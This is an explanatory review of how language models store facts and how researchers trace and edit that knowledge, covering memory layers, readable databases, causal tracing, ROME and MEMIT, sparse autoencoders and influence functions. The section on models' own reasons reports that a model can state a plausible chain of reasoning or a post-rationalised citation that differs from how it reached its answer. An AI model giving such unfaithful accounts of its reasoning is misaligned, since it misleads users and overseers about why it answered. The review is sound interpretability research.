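# Transparent knowledge use in language models: human-readable memory and post-hoc explanation

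## Where a language model keeps facts, and what transparency could mean

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every possible next token a probability, picks one and repeats. After "Napoleon was born in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Ajaccio", a town in Corsica. Researchers who study transparent knowledge use want to know where such a fact came from and whether anyone can see it, check it or change it. Some train a model in the ordinary way and then apply a method to explain its output, which is called post-hoc explanation. Others design the model so that whatever explains the answer, such as a line in a database, is used to compute it, which is called built-in interpretability.

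In an ordinary model the probabilities come from the weights, billions of adjustable numbers. Training shows the model real text and nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts. If the training text mentions Napoleon's birthplace often enough, the nudges add up and the model completes the sentence correctly. The usual measure of success is perplexity, where lower is better:

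$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If a model gives "Ajaccio" a probability of one half, its perplexity on that token is 2; if it gives one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Names and dates raise perplexity because grammar does little to predict them. But a low perplexity doesn't show whether the model memorised the town or read it a moment ago in a document, since the score is the same in both cases.

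### The fact in the weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A feed-forward layer then transforms the vector (the list of numbers) at each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and that their arithmetic looks like a lookup:

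$$FF(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}K^{\top})\,V$$

The rows of $K$ are keys and the rows of $V$ are values. Each key gets a score for how well it matches the input vector $\mathbf{x}$, the function $f$ typically sets negative scores to zero, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by the resulting scores. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys and gave annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to text about television shows.

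Each layer's prediction came from the sum of many cells, so the cells could not be read like separate files in a cabinet. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it.

On the usual account, early layers combine a name's tokens at its last token, feed-forward layers add facts about the person at that position, and the model then retrieves the relevant fact at the end of the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how localized the second step is, using 2,000 factual prompts for each of two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They replaced the activations at the name's position with those from a prompt about someone else, in as many layers as they could, to find a minimal set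 of untouched layers that still produced the right answer. That set averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between them. In roughly 80% of cases, a second search found a different set that also worked. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use these backup routes in an ordinary run, but even without them, no single layer holds the fact.

Researchers do not agree that feed-forward layers are the main store of facts. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory research, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) present both that hypothesis and a rival one that gives attention the larger role. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the evidence about layers as grounds for a testable hypothesis, not a strict claim about location. Parametric knowledge is the neutral name for whatever a model can produce from its weights alone.

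A model answering from parametric knowledge computes a probability for every token in its last step, so even if it never learned Napoleon's birthplace, some town is still the most probable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that when OpenAI's newest models do not know the correct answer to a factual question, GPT-6.2 Astra guesses 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort. These rates cover only the questions a model cannot answer correctly, not all questions, and Astra ranked second on the same test's measure of factual accuracy, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model can know many facts and still often guess when it lacks one, and its guesses read like the facts it knows.

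### A short history of separate memories

The alternative is to give the model an explicit memory, a store of separately addressable entries that it consults. This idea is older than the transformer. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) recounts that some very early neural-network work searched stored vectors for the nearest match. Jason Weston and colleagues proposed memory networks in 2014. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes the simplest version, in which the model writes each incoming item into an empty slot of an array, scores the slots against the question and retrieves the best one. For harder questions, it then retrieves a second slot, scored against both the question and the first result. End-to-end memory networks likewise made several passes over the memory before answering. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) presented a way to search very large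 sets of keys exactly and fast.

Around 2020 several groups attached stores of text to language models. Nearest-neighbour language models kept the whole training corpus available and searched it constantly. REALM added a single retrieval step to BERT, an earlier language model, for answering questions, while the later Retro retrieved text every 64 tokens, as Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) recount in *Memory³*. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents and places them in the model's input, became the popular version.

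*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines explicit memory as memory with an independent, controllable interface for storing or retrieving. The entries may be trained parameters. Explicit memory need not be human-readable, and people cannot read the entries in the largest recent systems.

### Memory made of vectors

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of a transformer's feed-forward layers with a lookup over millions of trainable keys and values. For a query vector $q$, the layer computes

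$$I=\text{top-}k(Kq),\qquad s=\text{softmax}(K_I\,q),\qquad y=s\,V_I$$

The memory layer finds the $k$ keys most similar to the query, converts their similarities into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of their values. Only $k$ entries take part, so a program can log exactly which ones were used. The extra capacity helps with facts in particular. A model with 373 million parameters scored 17.7 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and 28.1 with an improved memory of about a million values. But the entries used to produce "Ajaccio" would be unlabeled rows of numbers learned in training.

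DeepSeek's Engram module comes closer to text because its keys are words. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a 27-billion-parameter model that looks up the last two and the last three tokens in a table at every position. If each word of the example is one token, the keys at "born" are "was born" and "Napoleon was born". At "in", where the model has to produce the town, the keys are "born in" and "was born in", neither of which includes "Napoleon". Anything the table supplies about Napoleon must therefore enter at an earlier position, and attention has to carry it forward.

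The rows are no easier to interpret than the keys. The model uses eight hash functions (fixed rules that turn a phrase into a row number) for each of the two phrase lengths, so it fetches 16 vectors per position in each lookup layer. Unrelated phrases can share a row. A gate, a number between zero and one, then scales the result down when it fits the context badly.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the memory off in the finished model. The model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They acknowledge that removing a part the model trained with causes some disruption of its own, but a gap that wide is good evidence that the model relies on the store for facts. This evidence concerns the store as a whole, because no row in it corresponds to a single fact such as Napoleon's birthplace.

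DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model that uses such a memory, with 196 billion Engram parameters beside 552 billion in the main network. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a similar table with short token sequences as keys. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek adds a looked-up vector directly to the computation, whereas Qwen first passes it through a filter that mixes in vectors from earlier positions. This filter adds a step to tracing the influence of a table row.

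*MemoryLLM* (2026) is a partial exception to the rule that vectors are unreadable. It trains feed-forward layers on single tokens without their context, so a layer contributes the same vector for "Napoleon" in every sentence. Researchers can therefore study the layer token by token, though they still have to interpret each vector.

Memory³, the 2.4-billion-parameter model of Yang and colleagues, encodes readable passages in advance as the keys and values that attention uses, and recalls them while generating. This is meant to save compute, since the model must process plain text again at each use, and training knowledge into the weights takes a lot of compute even though using it afterward takes little. By their estimate, encoded passages take the least compute overall for knowledge that the model will use between about 0.5 and 13,400 times. Each memory corresponds to a passage, so a person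 can at least read what went in. However, to save space, the encoding keeps only part of what the model computes from the passage, and the readable version does not show which part was kept. Yang and colleagues list transparency among their motives but test only factuality, leaving the rest to future work.

### Memory made of text

With RAG, a search for Napoleon might return a biography containing the words "born in Ajaccio", and the model would answer with that text in its input. The model can also use facts stored in its weights, and Yang and colleagues note that the underlying model usually provides most of the knowledge used in a RAG system. So when a correct answer appears beside a correct page, a reader can't tell from that alone whether the answer came from the page or from training.

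A readable memory in the stricter sense consists of text entries that a person can read and edit and that the model consults one at a time. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, use Napoleon as their own example. A database entry has the form (entity, relation) → value:

(Napoleon, place of birth) → Ajaccio

When the model needs the town, it writes a lookup request. A program finds the entry and inserts the value into the text, and the model continues. Limited memory language models (LMLMs; "large memory" in the early version of the paper) learn to do this during training, while another design, ExplicitLM, puts its readable entries inside the network. The weights still hold general knowledge, for instance that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, but specific facts are stored outside them.

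The lookup is approximate. The program compares the request with the entries by similarity of meaning and rejects matches that score below 0.6. If no entry matches, the gap is visible, as it would not be in the weights. The lookup could also return a similar but wrong entry. A request for Napoleon's birthplace might fetch the entry for Napoleon III, who was born in Paris.

| Where "Ajaccio" is | Can a person read it? | Can a person trace an answer to it? | Can a person edit it? |
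|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, only infer it by analysis | Only roughly, to sets of layers | Yes, with uncertain side effects |
| Learned vector memory | Generally no | To the rows used, but a row is not a fact | A program can overwrite a row, but nobody can read off the effect |
| Retrieved document | Yes | To the documents supplied, which the model may not have used | Yes, but the weights keep their own version |
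| Readable database entry | Yes | To the entry fetched, if the answer really depends on it | Yes, though the weights may still hold the old fact |

### Four goals that people run together

Each column of the table represents a separate goal, and a design can do well on one and badly on another. Checking whether the answer is true is also a goal, but it has no column because none of the four forms provides it.

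Inspecting means finding out what the store contains before anyone asks a question. This is easy when the entries are text, because a reader can search for "Napoleon" and read the results. Coverage, the share of the model's knowledge that is in readable form, limits what inspection can reveal. A complete printout of the database would still omit everything the model stored in its weights during training.

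Tracing starts from an answer and works back to the entry that produced it. A trace is judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Displaying an entry next to an answer does not establish that the entry produced it. To test for faithfulness, one can change the entry to "Bastia", another Corsican town, and ask again. If the model still answers "Ajaccio", the original entry did not determine the answer, however well it matched. Tracing is also possible when people cannot read the entries. A memory layer can provide an exact log of the rows that contributed to an answer, even though the log would mean nothing to the person who asked for it.

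Access to an entry does not guarantee that changing it will have predictable effects. After an edit, the model should give the new town however a user phrases the question, and its answers about other people should stay the same. Hochman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that the most effective places to edit a fact in the weights often differ from the places that standard methods identify as its location. Readable stores avoid that problem but have another, called residual knowledge, which is facts that remain in the weights although the designers meant to keep them only in the store. If "Ajaccio" is still in the weights, deleting the entry may not change what a user sees.

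A transparent system can still be wrong. The entry (Napoleon, place of birth) → Bastia would be readable, an answer of "Bastia" might be traced to it with certainty, and an editor could correct it in seconds, but the answer would be false until someone did. Alternatively, the model might not use the false entry and instead produce the right town from its weights, leaving the user with a true answer and a misleading explanation. Someone who wants to know where Napoleon was born needs evidence from outside the system, such as a baptismal record or a biography that cites one. A bare database entry gives that person a definite claim to look up, but it only repeats the answer and provides no independent support for it.

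## Explaining stored knowledge after training

A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained. It may use the model's activations (the vectors each layer computes while processing a text), its weights, its training data or the text it writes. The main methods address different questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
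|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, with labels that people supply | A classifier and its accuracy | Can a simple calculation read this information off the activations? |
| Causal tracing | A prompt, run with and without damage to the name in it | An effect for each layer and position | Which activations can bring the right answer back? |
| Weight editing | A fact and its replacement | Changed weights | Does a change here alter this fact and leave others alone? |
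| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of activations | A dictionary of recurring features | Into what parts can one split the activations? |
| Influence function | An answer and the training examples | A score for each example | How would the answer change without this example? |
| Text matching | An answer and the training text | Passages with the same words | Where did the model meet this wording? |
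| Stated reasons | A request for an explanation | More text | What explanation does the model give? |

### Probes

A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents birthplaces could run thousands of sentences about people through it and record the activations at one layer. The researcher would then label each sentence with the person's country of birth and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

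A model may not use the information that a probe recovers from it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which probes accurately recovered information from randomised representations. In other experiments, probes detected properties that came from the input words and played no part in the model's predictions. Madsen and colleagues are from Guide Labs, which builds models with built-in interpretability, so they have an interest in criticising the rival post-hoc approach, but the objection is sound.

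In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a medical task. They gave 400 case descriptions to the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%) in its written answers. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it scores a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

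The gap between those two figures is smaller than it looks, because the 45% depends on where the model sets the threshold between urgent and routine, while AUROC measures only ranking. The sample also favors the probe. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of them were hazardous. A classifier that only distinguished the two sources would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's 0.98 is considerably higher, so the activations probably did contain medical information that the answers failed to reflect.

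Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the answers. They computed the direction that separates the activations for hazards the model caught from those for hazards it missed, and added it to the activations while the model wrote. At the highest strength, this fixed 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it fixed 5 and spoiled 5, while a random direction fixed 7. The direction overlapped only moderately with the one that separates hazardous from harmless cases, so a better intervention may exist. But this one left most of the errors uncorrected, even though the probe could tell the cases apart almost perfectly.

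### Causal tracing on one fact

Causal tracing comes closer to showing how a model uses stored knowledge, because it changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and illustrated it with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives probabilities for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure runs the model three times.

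1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and a program records the activation at every layer and position. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the input vectors for the tower's name and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again, but at one chosen layer and position it overwrites the damaged activation with the clean one from the first run. The remaining layers compute as usual from there.

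Two differences summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect}=p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}=0.923-0.001=0.922$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If restoring the activation at the last piece of the name raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.6 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the total. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position maps where a clean activation is enough to recover the answer. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together; Hase and colleagues restored ten in this example.

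Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs, and corruption lowered it by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward layer's contribution at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

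A clean activation at the end of the name might help only because it identifies the tower for later layers, without containing the word "Seattle". To check what the later layers were doing, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward contributions at the name in their corrupted state and restored activations again. Restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring them in higher layers still had most of its effect. Freezing attention made no similar difference. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers do something necessary between the name and the answer, and it is the main basis for the usual account of factual recall.

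### Rewriting the fact in the weights

If a middle feed-forward layer holds the fact, changing that layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix $W$ in the layer as a store that turns a key vector $k$ into a value vector $v$, so that $Wk \approx v$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs a key for the tower. It runs the name through the model after 50 random snippets of text and averages the activations at the name's last token, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty if the model starts to complete "The Space Needle is a" differently. The last step changes the matrix:

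$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The edit works because the denominator cancels when $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by $k_*$, leaving $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from them, so that other subjects keep their values as far as possible. On a question-answering benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

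ROME makes one edit at a time, and the damage accumulates. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves for thousands of new keys and values at once, and used it to spread the change over six layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, and in 89.7% when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, against 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 ROME edits, those three figures were 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9%, so the edits effectively broke the model. MEMIT's result is impressive, though accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts is a mild test of side effects. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), warns that sequential or batched edits readily spread to facts the editor did not mean to change.

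A successful edit does not show that tracing found where the model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects barely predicted edit success across 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how well ROME could rewrite the fact at the same layer. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better where the effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

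Part of the reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer tested. It averaged 99% of the maximum possible improvement at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't prove that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit. Tracing was somewhat related to success in one of them, where the editor raises the probability of the true answer after a noised name, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better. The redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found in 2026 suggests an explanation. If several sets of layers can each deliver a fact, an edit may override the old answer without changing every place that supports it.

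Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study how information moves through a model, but their result rules out using it to choose where to edit.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher thought of labelling, and tracing needs a prompt with a known answer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need neither. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

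$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat{h}=\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a dictionary entry, or feature, and $z_j$ is how strongly it is active. In this popular version, TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they share. Early work found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. A user might similarly see a feature for Corsica become active after Napoleon's name. Researchers have since trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the method can be applied to large models.

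Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE's dictionary reflects the model or the training run that produced it. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared only if the vectors that detect it and the vectors that write it gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The pairs shared 42% of their features with dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% with dictionaries of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

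Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So a clear label doesn't guarantee that a second run would produce the same explanation. An older kind of SAE, with a different activation function and a penalty on total activity, was more stable across runs.

Later work makes this result less discouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This is not directly an improvement on 30%, since Paulo and Belrose had already found more overlap in smaller models and smaller dictionaries. More usefully, the paper found that many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none,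 and that the unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to allow for their being active less often. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in each run, though each run divided it differently.

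Feature stability also depends on $k$, the number of features the SAE allows to be active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features on Pythia-70m recurred across three seeds at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$. They could also use a single run to predict which features were stable, mainly from how closely a feature's nearest neighbours in the dictionary surrounded it. At $k=64$ the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 when based on how often the feature was active. A user could therefore discard many doubtful features without training more SAEs.

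Even a stable feature may not be real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs captured about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. If facts about obscure people correspond to rarely active features, an SAE would be most likely to miss those features.

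Korznikov and colleagues then used real models, chiefly Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had one part held at or near random values. The best of these baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The baseline scored 0.69 and the full SAE 0.72 at identifying a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single feature. In a third test, the researchers tried to edit facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. The baseline scored 0.73 on this test and the full SAE 0.72.

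The baseline that came closest to full SAEs on editing was only partly random. It could turn each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of thousands of dimensions. With directions completely fixed at random, the editing score was about 0.6, and in one design the share of variance captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so training does add something. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the approach. That seems right, because a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that the model actually uses a feature.

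### From an answer back to the training data

Everything so far concerns what happens inside the model. One can also ask where the knowledge came from. The direct way to find out whether a document taught the model that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio would be to train the model again without it, once for every document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

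$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z'$ is the answer under study and $z$ is a training document. The loss $L$ is low when the model assigns a text high probability, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that makes $z$ more probable also makes $z'$ more probable, and the score is high. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights.

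The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. For a large model, $H$ is also far too big to invert, so all practical methods approximate it. Even a perfect estimate would only measure the effect of removing one document at a time. If thousands of documents mention Ajaccio, removing any one changes almost nothing, although together they are the whole reason for the answer.

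In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scaled the method to an 8-billion-parameter model and its full 160-billion-token training corpus. They compared their version, TrackStar, with BM25, an old search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. They measured influence by how much the probability of the answer rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

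Many of the influential passages did not contain the fact but strengthened general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of word follows a given relation. This is a discovery for researchers studying the model, but it doesn't help a reader check Napoleon's birthplace, because the passage that most influenced the answer may not mention Napoleon. The two rankings did become more similar as models and training runs grew.

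Even so, a high score might reflect some feature that merely accompanies the fact. To test for this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained a fact, and checked that only the first model preferred the right answer. They then looked at whether the removed sentences had high influence scores. In GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact. They also report an earlier result on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

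Checks like this take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applied influence functions to grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining. Most users will have to trust the scores without checking them, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data for matching words instead of relying on an estimate. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. The system finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training text. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and uses BM25 to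 put the most relevant documents first. An index sorts the 4.6 trillion training tokens in advance, so the search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a training document with the same words and look at the page it came from.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or as supporting evidence or a citation for it. The model may have learned the fact from documents that word it differently, which the search would miss. The matching page may also be wrong. Small changes in wording can hide a source, as *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found with computer code. Renaming the variables in a copied program breaks the long matches into short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than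 a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

### The model's own reasons

The easiest method is to ask the model. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. A model generates explanations token by token, like any other text, and ordinary training does nothing to make the stated reason match the computation. Madsen and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2023 to 2025, point out that a model can reach an answer one way and write a plausible chain of reasoning that describes another. For example, it could produce "Ajaccio" from its weights and then credit a biography that happens to agree, which would be a post-rationalised citation.

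Researchers can test some of these statements. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model receives a question and several pieces of information, then states which pieces it relied on. The researchers remove one piece at a time, sample four new answers without it and see whether the answer changes. They then train the model on the results and report that this makes its statements more accurate. This is progress because it ties the model's explanations to the measured effect of removing information.

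The test measures dependence in a narrow sense. If a biography in the input gives Napoleon's birthplace as Ajaccio, but the model would have answered "Ajaccio" without it, the biography counts as having no influence, even if the model did draw on it. The method also covers only information in the input. Nobody can remove Napoleon's birthplace from the weights for one run and restore it for the next, so a model's claim that it "remembers" a fact from training remains much harder to check.

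### The case for explaining afterwards

The strongest argument for all these methods is that they work on models that already exist. Pre-training a large model even once is expensive, and hundreds of millions of people use models that no one designed to be readable. For those models, a post-hoc explanation is usually the only one available. The methods differ in the access they need. Anyone can ask a model for its reasons, but tracing, probes and SAEs need its activations, and OLMoTrace needs the complete training data, which most companies do not release.

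Methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data also work on more than facts, unlike a database that maps (Napoleon, place of birth) to Ajaccio. When OLMo correctly solved a competition problem, OLMoTrace found a line of arithmetic from the solution word for word in the data from the last stage of training. Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and open-ended writing.

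The methods have improved, partly because of the criticism. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to cover thousands of answers and the whole training corpus, whereas earlier influence studies on models of this size covered fewer than 100 answers and a small sample of the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from features that recurred across many SAEs. These dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues offer their random baselines as a routine check on new SAEs.

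Building the explanation into the model has not solved every problem that defeats post-hoc methods, either. Basu and colleagues also ran their medical test on Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through thousands of concepts with human-readable names. Changing the concepts related to each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from changing concepts at random.

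## The argument for building the explanation into the model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot read. Rudin's conclusion, as Basu and colleagues summarise it, was that high-stakes decisions need models that are interpretable in themselves, not explanations added later. Madsen and colleagues made a similar case for language models in August 2026. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

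1. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text and for nothing else.
2. A model can therefore predict well without computing anything that people could read, such as a single number for how much a text concerns Corsica.
3. Post-hoc methods presuppose readable variables. Where the model has none, a probe or a sparse autoencoder will usually still return a result, and that result may describe nothing that the model uses.
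4. Even a correct post-hoc explanation applies only to the model that one training run happened to produce. Another run could yield an equally accurate model that works differently.
5. Developers can add readable variables to the training objective and make the model's predictions depend on them.
6. So where people have to rely on explanations, developers should build them in, not search for them afterwards.

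Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that post-hoc explanations are correct, but this doesn't mean they are wrong. Madsen and colleagues accept that each of the methods could succeed in principle. Causal tracing, for instance, found layers that GPT-2 XL needed to recall a fact.

Madsen and colleagues cite work in which models of nearly identical accuracy yielded contradictory explanations, with the same feature counting for an output in one model and against it in another. Such variation between training runs is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to draw general conclusions, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know why a particular deployed model gave a certain answer. Building the explanation into the model removes only part of the problem. If developers fix a list of concepts before training, every run will produce explanations in the same vocabulary, but two runs could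 still give "Corsica" different weights in the same answer.

The remaining claim, that developers can make predictions depend on readable variables, is an engineering one. Most of the dispute is about whether it is true and what the drawbacks are.

### Five conditions

A variable with a readable name may have no effect on the model's answer, or may affect it in a way the name misdescribes. Madsen and colleagues therefore set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable.

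An explanation is native only if its variables help compute the model's output. A probe's classifier does not help compute it, since the model gives the same answer with or without the probe.

Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. Let $\ell_y$ be the model's output score for token $y$, the raw number that it later converts into a probability. Suppose an explanation credits the concept "Corsica" with 2.0 points of the score for "Ajaccio" (all the numbers in this example are invented). Switching the concept off should then change the score by $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y=-2.0$. A researcher runs the model with the concept off and observes $\Delta\ell_y=-1.7$. The condition is

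$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

where $\xi$ is the largest error that the users will accept. The error here is 0.3, so the explanation passes if $\xi$ is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.1.

A model's reaction to an intervention is poor evidence of how the model normally works unless the altered state also occurred during training. If a researcher replaces "Napoleon" with a symbol that never appeared in training, the answer may change only because the input is strange.

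Interpretation requires the human description of each variable to be accurate. Coverage requires the variables together to account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation to report any remainder.

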